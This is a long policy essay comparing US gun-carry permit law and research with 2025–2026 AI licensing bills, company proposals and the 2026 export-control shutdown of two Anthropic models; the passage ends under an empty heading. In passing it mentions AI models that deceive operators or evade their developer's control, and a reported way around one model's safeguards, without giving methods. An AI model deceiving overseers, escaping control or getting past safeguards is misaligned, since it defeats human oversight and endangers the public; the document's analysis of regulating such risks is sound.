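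Most shop owners have probably never thought about whether to allow guns, so the default determines whether customers can carry them in their shops. Owners who don't mind guns may also not want to put up a sign that alarms other customers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito imagined a woman with a permit who stops for gas, buys lunch, visits a drugstore and a dry cleaner, and shops for groceries. He wrote that unless each business had given permission, she could be a criminal "at least six times over" by evening.

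The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already blocked New York's version of the default rule for property open to the public in *Antonyuk v. James*, a challenge to the state's replacement law. The court first ruled in 2023, and it reached the same conclusions in October 2024 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of another gun ruling. It also blocked a requirement that applicants list their social media accounts. It let the state keep its character test, references and training, because states have long disarmed people they considered dangerous. The court ruled only on the law as written, so an applicant refused for reasons unrelated to danger can still sue. In April 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

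The Ninth Circuit had meanwhile upheld Hawaii's default rule. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Beck and O'Grady (2025) argued that the Supreme Court should take their clients' case mainly because of the resulting conflict. On June 25, 2026, the Court struck down the rule 6–3. Hawaii had relied mostly on colonial laws against hunting on other people's land, which Alito considered too different from a rule about shops. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the case was about property rights, since states are generally free to define what a visitor may do on someone else's land.

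Alito wrote that Hawaii's new laws "achieved a similar result" to the old permit rule. That overstates their effect on licensing, because thousands of private residents now hold a license that almost nobody could get before. It is more plausible as a claim about where license holders could carry guns. Six Ninth Circuit judges had calculated that Hawaii's law banned guns, outright or by default, on 96.4 percent of Maui County's publicly accessible land. The state objected that the figure included parks and beaches. Land area is also an odd measure, since people spend most of their day on a small part of the land.

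The ruling covered only the default rule. On August 10, 2026, Graber (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *Wolford v. Lopez* that the default rule and the ban on guns in banks and some shared parking areas must remain blocked. Hawaii may keep enforcing its bans at beaches, parks and places that serve alcohol while the case continues. The four other states' default rules are now vulnerable too.

Gun-control advocates have been open about the purpose of these laws. Sam Levy of Everytown praised New Jersey for having "blunted the impact" of the 2022 ruling, according to Bearing Arms. But unlike a sheriff's idea of good cause, a list of banned places at least applies to everyone with an ordinary permit, and a court can read it.

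### Carry permits and violent crime

The main defense of the old rules was that they prevented violence. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2019), which studied 33 states that adopted shall-issue or looser laws between 1981 and 2007. It compared each state with a "synthetic control," a weighted mix of states without such a law whose earlier crime rates had followed a similar path. For Texas, the mix was mostly California and Wisconsin, with a little Nebraska. The paper treated any gap in crime that opened between a state and its control after adoption as the effect of the law.

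Ten years after a state changed its law, its violent crime rate was on average 13 to 15 percent higher than its synthetic control's. In a state with 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people, that would be about 50 more than it would have had without the change.

The method works only if the mix of comparison states shows what would have happened without the law. Crime fell steeply in California and New York in the 1990s for reasons that may have had nothing to do with carry permits, so a state compared with them could look worse than it should. Donohue and his colleagues reported similar results when they left out the comparison states one at a time. Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell, who have long disputed such findings, replied that the estimate was fragile and depended on modeling choices.

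Other research increasingly supports Donohue's side. In the 2024 edition of its review of gun-law studies, the research organization RAND gave its highest rating to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase firearm homicides. That rating requires at least three sound studies that agree and draw on at least two independent data sets. It covers the direction of the effect but not its size, so it doesn't confirm the 13 to 15 percent figure.

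Crime can rise even if permit holders don't commit the additional crimes themselves. In a working paper on 47 large cities, Donohue and other colleagues (2022) found that gun thefts rose by about 35 percent after states loosened their carry laws, and that police solved a smaller share of violent crimes. A gun left in a parked car is easier to steal than one at home. Hawaii had only eight revocations in 2025, with 3,764 license holders at the end of the year. That is reassuring about the license holders, but it doesn't account for crimes by other people, so it is weak evidence about the total effect on crime.

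No study yet seems to have isolated the effect of ending the need standards in 2022. Bearing Arms pointed out that New Jersey's crime rate has not jumped, but this is weak evidence because violence was falling across the country from its pandemic peak. An effect of 14 percent that built up evenly over ten years would be about 5 percent after three and a half, and a national decline could easily hide that. The effect could well be smaller in New Jersey than in the earlier states, since it still has few permits per person and more requirements. The training requirement may not do much to reduce the effect. Straight Arrow News' *NYC training demand rises for carry permits; NJ sets application records* described a working paper on shall-issue states that concluded training mandates alone were unlikely to offset looser carry laws, though only a handful of states had changed their mandates.

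### Fewer permits and fair permits

If the 13 to 15 percent estimate is right, it is a strong reason to have fewer permits, but it does not show that a sheriff should choose who gets them. A may-issue law both limits the number of permits and lets officials pick the holders. Studies that compare states' crime rates before and after a change in the law can't separate the effects of the two.

Los Angeles County had 197 active licenses in 2017. A lottery among residents who passed a background check and a firearms course could have put the same number of licensed guns on the street. The sheriff's choices improved on a lottery only if he picked safer people. There is little reason to think he did, because his office had favored insiders and overlooked gaps in some applicants' criminal histories. The Massachusetts police chiefs who mostly refused people with a record of assault or drug abuse have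 a stronger case that their choices made the public safer.

The lottery would have been fairer than the sheriff's discretion, but it would still fail the Supreme Court's test because most ordinary applicants would lose. A shall-issue system can lawfully treat every applicant alike and still lead to more shootings.

Legislators can also try to reduce the harm through the requirements listed in the law. In a public-health study of four decades of changes in carry laws, Doucette and colleagues (2023) found higher rates of gun assault where shall-issue laws let people with convictions for violent misdemeanors get permits. A clerk can check for such a conviction, and a rule that excludes everyone who has one applies whether or not the applicant knows the sheriff.

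## What AI licensing proposals would let officials decide

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. That July, "Frontier AI Regulation," a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce such standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework under which an independent body would license developers.

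The AI licensing proposals of 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to be read as permit rules. With gun permits, the main question was whether an official could refuse an applicant who met every listed requirement. Most of the newer AI proposals require no application, and a developer could release its model unless an official or a judge stopped it. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

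### A test with no passing grade

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. Developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, possibly including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system "unless that person is in compliance" with these duties. Fines would start at $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

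The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as banning deployment until a model meets them. The department would test, for instance, how likely a model is to deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons, and then give the developer a report. Read literally, the bill would let a company that cooperated fully release its model immediately after receiving an alarming report. The bill is therefore closer to a shall-issue rule than to a may-issue one.

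But the text never defines how much cooperation is enough. It includes no limit on requests for material, no deadline for finishing the tests, and no certificate of compliance. A gun law would work the same way if it let people carry only while "participating" in a firearms course of unspecified length. An Energy Secretary who disliked a company could keep asking for more data, and the company would have to wait or risk at least $365 million a year in fines. The bill has no appeal procedure, so the company would have to sue under general administrative law.

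Delays might also happen without ill will. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. It also said that the duty to supply information, backed by fines, was already de facto regulation and would certainly grow into active regulation.

The bill would require the Secretary to recommend to Congress, within 360 days, a permanent system that includes "licensing requirements." If that system reused the bill's definitions, officials could refuse almost any application. A "loss-of-control scenario," for example, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which would cover a customer-service chatbot that ignores an order to keep its answers short. So broad a definition does little harm as a topic for research, but as a ground for refusal it would apply to every model on the market.

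The bill had not moved since its referral to committee in September 2025, according to a June 2026 copy of *S. 2938*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require developers to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. In Los Angeles County, by contrast, people who applied for a gun license went without one when officials missed the deadline.

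In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. The blueprint also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. The requirement is in effect a shall-issue permit rule, because every developer that waits gets to release its model. An evaluation could still matter if a bad result led to lawsuits or lost government contracts, but Khan found that the blueprint addresses liability only in one sentence stating a principle.

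Anthropic published a different plan eight days later. As Khan describes it, the government would test models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft, and could "block or reverse deployments that fail." Officials would have little room to favor or punish anyone if the agency published the tests and the passing score in advance, but if they decided afterward what counts as failure, they would have about as much room as a sheriff deciding whether a permit applicant has good cause.

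The plan was risky for Anthropic because it proposed a new power for a government that had already acted against the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. Two days after the plan came out, federal export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models.

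### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill would let developers release models without permission, but the Commerce Secretary "may issue an emergency order" suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk."

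A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
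- it evades the control of its developer or user.

These numbers measure the size of the harm but not its probability. Suppose Model A has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and Model B has a 50 percent chance of contributing to one that kills 40 and injures nobody else. Model B's expected death toll is twice as high (20 against 10), but only Model A could meet the threshold. The Secretary would have to judge whether a 1 percent chance is "material."

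The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because the text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A risk can be present today even if the harm is unlikely or years away, so a Secretary could defend an order against a model that was not about to cause harm.

The word "may" in the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary decline to act against a dangerous model, whereas in Hawaii's gun law it let a police chief refuse a qualified applicant. If two companies' models presented the same risk, the Secretary could stop one and ignore the other. The blocked company could argue in court that this was arbitrary, but it would need evidence about its competitor's model, which it is unlikely to have.

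An order is provisional at first and takes effect when the company receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too urgent. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on new findings. A model could therefore stay blocked for 135 days before the first renewal.

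If the Secretary fails to decide on time, the company can release its model again. The Secretary cannot issue a final order while a timely hearing request is undecided, and the provisional order's time limit keeps running in the meantime.

The Secretary makes the final decision about the Secretary's own order, so the hearing is not independent. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the text does not define that phrase. Until there is a final order, the company can go to court only to argue that the law is unconstitutional, not that the Secretary misread the evidence. After that, a federal court in Washington can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges check whether an official considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and they can uphold a decision they would not have made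 themselves.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. Provisional orders would go to Congress within three days but would not have to be published, so a model could become unavailable for up to 45 days without a public explanation.

One clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official gave a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival, the clause might not apply.

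The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, not developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate," a judgment much like a police chief's opinion of an applicant's character. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but they could not stop a release themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that for somewhat smaller developers, an unlicensed auditor would check only whether the company followed its own safety framework.

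The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage, but not lower them. Because so few companies are near the top, a higher threshold might exempt one particular company. As of September, the bill was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

### Anthropic's court-ordered alternative

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

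The main difference is that a judge would make the decision. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators.

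The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary can issue an emergency order without considering the model's benefits.

Suppose the Commerce Department learns that a newly released model has given testers usable help with a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the model offline that day. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would petition a court, and the model would stay available until the judge acted. If that took three weeks and the developer had published the weights, the order would come too late to matter.

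Anthropic's draft has the advantage if the report is wrong or the Secretary is using it as an excuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could lose its product for up to 45 days before any court examined the evidence, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first.

The two proposals would also treat uncertain evidence differently. If half the experts considered the risk serious and half did not, a court would probably uphold a carefully explained order from the Secretary under one proposal. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would probably lose, because it has to make the case and the judge need not trust its experts. Massachusetts and California showed how differently officials can apply a single gun law. A threshold of 50 people could likewise stop many models or hardly any, depending on who applies it.

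AI safety advocates strongly criticized the draft, which would let outside evaluators certify themselves and never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim wrote that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, since it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. But he found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

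A spokesperson said the draft was consistent with Anthropic's June framework. But in June the company wanted the government to be able to block models that failed a test, and by October it wanted the government to have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. Hashim attributed the change to the company's treatment by a "capricious executive branch." The order of events fits that explanation, though companies also have commercial reasons to prefer a weaker regulator.

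### Other bills and the Senate talks

The AI Kill Switch Act may give an official even more discretion than the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving two of its models. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down models "that the government deems too dangerous," according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news story posted by Lieu's office, reported that the department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but this would be a weak check if the department could ignore their advice.

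In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some releases, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. When *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

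Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models, which would amount to pre-approval only if the board could then refuse a release. Judging by its title, the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) is a prohibition, so its closest parallel in gun law is Illinois's former flat ban on carrying handguns.

### The proposals compared

Four of the proposals are specific enough to compare in detail.

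| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Energy Secretary, by deciding what cooperation requires | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation |
| Standard | Taking part in tests; no passing grade | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Similar thresholds; the risk must be imminent | None for release |
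| Deadline | None | Orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | A set period for the evaluation |
| Default on silence | Unclear; could be no release | Release | Release | Release |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | Secretary, at the hearing | Commerce Department | None, since CAISI cannot block |
| Appeal | None provided | Hearing before the Secretary, then a federal court | A judge makes the first decision | No refusal to appeal |
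| Publicity | Classified tests; report to the developer; yearly findings to Congress | Final orders public, with redactions | A court case | Developer's own reports, with redactions |

The next table sorts the proposals by type. Of these, a mandatory vetting plan from the think tank Third Way comes closest to a may-issue permit.

| Proposal | Type | Deciding phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Shall-issue in form | No deployment "unless that person is in compliance" |
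| OpenAI's blueprint | Shall-issue in effect | "the evaluator cannot block deployment" (Khan's description) |
| Third Way's vetting plan | May-issue | "Is this model safe to release?" |
| Anthropic's June framework | Blocking power | "block or reverse deployments that fail" (Khan's description) |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocking power | The Secretary "may issue an emergency order" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Blocking power | Models "that the government deems too dangerous" (Politico's description) |
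| Senate talks | Blocking power | "the power to block the release of certain models" (Stan's description) |
| Anthropic's October draft | Blocking power, used by a judge | The court decides "without deference" |

### The case for mandatory vetting

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether it should reach the public. In the Third Way memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers this a critical gap. He wants every frontier model reviewed, and a model that failed could not be released.

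Developers now submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, so they can stop whenever a test becomes inconvenient. CAISI's $15 million budget is also too small for systematic testing, and Sexton would raise it to at least $100 million a year. He points out that the country already checks medicines, nuclear technology and cars before they reach the public. (The comparison with cars is weak. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall later, which is closer to a blocking power.)

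His best argument is that officials can control release decisions even without a licensing law. In 2026, the White House already made the final decision through executive orders and export controls, and it did not have to give reasons. He thinks a law could at least make the decision depend on evidence about the model instead of on the developer's relationship with the president.

It could do that only if the law contained a usable standard. "Is this model safe to release?" is as open a question as whether a gun applicant has good cause. No capable model is perfectly safe, so the answer depends on how much risk the reviewer will tolerate. Sexton wants reviews to be transparent and comprehensive, and decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible. A reviewer could meet all of these procedural requirements and still demand whatever level of safety they liked.

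If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made the licensing decisions, an administration could use that authority for reasons other than safety. The White House would have less influence if licensed private auditors decided instead, but the companies would be paying the people who judge their models, and the auditors would find it harder to get classified information about threats.

### The case against pre-approval

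Government approval of AI models gained support in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed unusual skill at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on developers, as the need standards put it on gun applicants. The developers' burden would be even harder to meet, because no series of tests can prove that a model will never cause serious harm, while a gun applicant could at least produce a written death threat.

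The White House soon softened its position. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro's May essay for the Center for Data Innovation, argued that requiring government permission for a release would inevitably make it a political decision. Companies would then compete on their standing with regulators as well as on the quality of their models. The licenses Los Angeles gave to judges and prosecutors suggest Castro is right to worry.

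He also warned about delay. Developers release new models every few months, whereas the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The FAA's review is one of the slowest in government, and a law could set a much shorter limit, as OpenAI's blueprint would. But a short limit is useful only if the agency can finish a serious evaluation within it. If models are approved automatically when the agency misses the deadline, an underfunded office will let dangerous ones through.

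Foreign developers are a harder problem for supporters of licensing. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, and people in the United States can download the ones with published weights. Castro concludes that American companies would bear the burden while criminals got similar tools elsewhere. Castro's argument is strongest for skills that foreign models already have. If an American model is the first with some dangerous ability, even a few months' delay could give software companies time to fix the flaws it can find.

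He would rather spend more on CAISI, keep its testing cooperative and repair insecure software. Sexton also wants a better-funded CAISI, and both men fear political favoritism. They disagree mainly about what happens without a licensing law. Castro wrote that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily hold up the company's releases. A few weeks later the government interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models, although no licensing law was in place. This weakens the argument that not having such a law protects companies from political pressure, though it doesn't show that a new law would be fairer.

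### Legal limits on an approval rule

A licensing law could also fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks to a rule that would require a company to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or offering access to it. Mark and Scher favor such rules and both work for organizations concerned about catastrophic AI risks, so the obstacles they concede deserve attention.

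Mark and Scher expect a carefully designed approval rule to survive a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a license to share an encryption program he had written, and a federal trial court agreed with him that his software was speech. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected too. They doubt that a model's weights are, because nobody uses billions of numbers to express an idea to another person. But people express themselves through the text that models produce, so a court might still treat a ban on a model as a restraint on its users' speech.

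Courts allow a licensing rule for speech, an "administrative prior restraint," only if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision and provides access to a court. The government must also justify a refusal. George Young's prior-restraint argument against Hawaii's gun law failed, but an AI developer would have a better chance because its product generates text.

The Risk Evaluation Act would be the bill most exposed to this challenge because it provides none of the four safeguards. The FRONTIER Act has a version of each, although "material" risk is a vague standard and the company has to wait before a court can examine the evidence. Anthropic's draft would be the easiest to defend. If a court decided that a safety rule had nothing to do with the content of speech, the government might not need the safeguards. Mark and Scher acknowledge that it could be hard to argue that a test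 of whether a model will write out instructions for a bioweapon has nothing to do with content.

The president probably cannot create a general licensing system alone. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Congress could let an agency update the rules as models change, but agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Mark and Scher fear this process will be too slow for AI and consider it the biggest legal obstacle to approval rules.

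They are less worried about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Courts are more likely to find an entitlement under a shall-issue law, which requires officials to approve everyone who meets listed conditions, than under a may-issue law, which lets officials refuse qualified applicants. The law that gives officials the most room to treat developers unfairly may therefore also give developers the weakest claim to a fair procedure.

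### Who would gain

OpenAI's blueprint would replace several state laws with a single federal one and leave OpenAI in charge of its own releases. Khan also suggested that mandatory audits and evaluations could be a financial barrier for startups trying to reach the frontier, depending on who pays and where the law sets its threshold.

Anthropic's October draft would protect the company and its competitors from the kind of sudden order that interrupted Anthropic's business in June. That protection was especially valuable to Anthropic while it prepared to go public. The losers would be people harmed by a model that the Commerce Department had good reason to fear but could not yet prove dangerous.

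The FRONTIER Act came out of a trade. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to LawAI, and Trahan said Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to work on one. The override in the first draft would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July covers a narrower set of state laws but has no expiration date. Developers would benefit from having fewer rules to follow. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, complained that the first draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

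Licensed auditors would also benefit, because the largest developers would have to hire them, and people harmed by a model could sue its auditor only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to take a company's main product offline for weeks, and might be able to influence a company just by mentioning that power.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department could demand the weights of every leading American model. The government would learn much more about the technology, but it would also have to protect the weights from foreign spies.

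The AI Kill Switch Act would be easiest to comply with for companies that keep their models on their own machines, since they can already switch off access. A developer that publishes its weights cannot shut down other people's copies. Unless the law made an exception, requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their models could stop American companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced ones, even if no official ever ordered a shutdown.

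## How the US government controlled AI releases in 2026

While lawmakers were still drafting these bills, the Trump administration restricted three new AI models. It used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models and made an informal request to OpenAI about the third. Each restriction ended within three weeks, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

The administration's concern began with Anthropic's Mythos. In April, Anthropic shared the model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding software flaws made it too risky to distribute more widely, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May.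 The government already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from 2024.

### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber skills and a threshold that officials share with developers "as appropriate." The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the two work together to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

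The 30 days run before the model goes to those partners, so the public may wait longer. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the government did. The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision, but joining the process is voluntary, so a developer that heard nothing could still release its model.

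Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite this part of the order as their authority for a licensing rule, but they can still use the powers they already have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Under Section 5, the order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days.

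### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of approved organizations doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

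What happened next is disputed. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic's public statements don't mention such a request.

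At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export rules normally apply to published categories of goods and destinations. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a specified export now needs a license. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

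This letter was much broader. Anthropic would need a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The restriction also covered "deemed exports," in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but not why the restriction was necessary.

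Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans whom the letter did not cover. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for safety.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts."

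### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets it require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

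Mayer Brown's lawyers found several new steps in this reasoning. This was the first time the department had applied technology controls to a whole AI model, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only weights.

The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if they never receive the code or underlying technology. Companies had relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and the lawyers took this as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, since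 legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power that is in doubt.

The letter's worldwide reach is the hardest part to reconcile with the regulation. The regulation concerns particular countries' intelligence services, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer. The department might have argued that anyone with an account could pass the model's answers to a hostile government, but that is also true of Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

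### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked, for instance:

- whether other available models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard;
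- whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pause voluntarily before ordering it to stop;
- what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

They also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they said the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They wanted answers by June 26, but the department does not appear to have published any.

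On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

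The court never decided that question. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." The government could still send a similar letter, and if it again withdrew the letter within weeks, a new lawsuit might well end without a ruling.

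Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit. When a reporter asked about the suit, the company repeated that it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with Lutnick at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to avoid another court fight with the government.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

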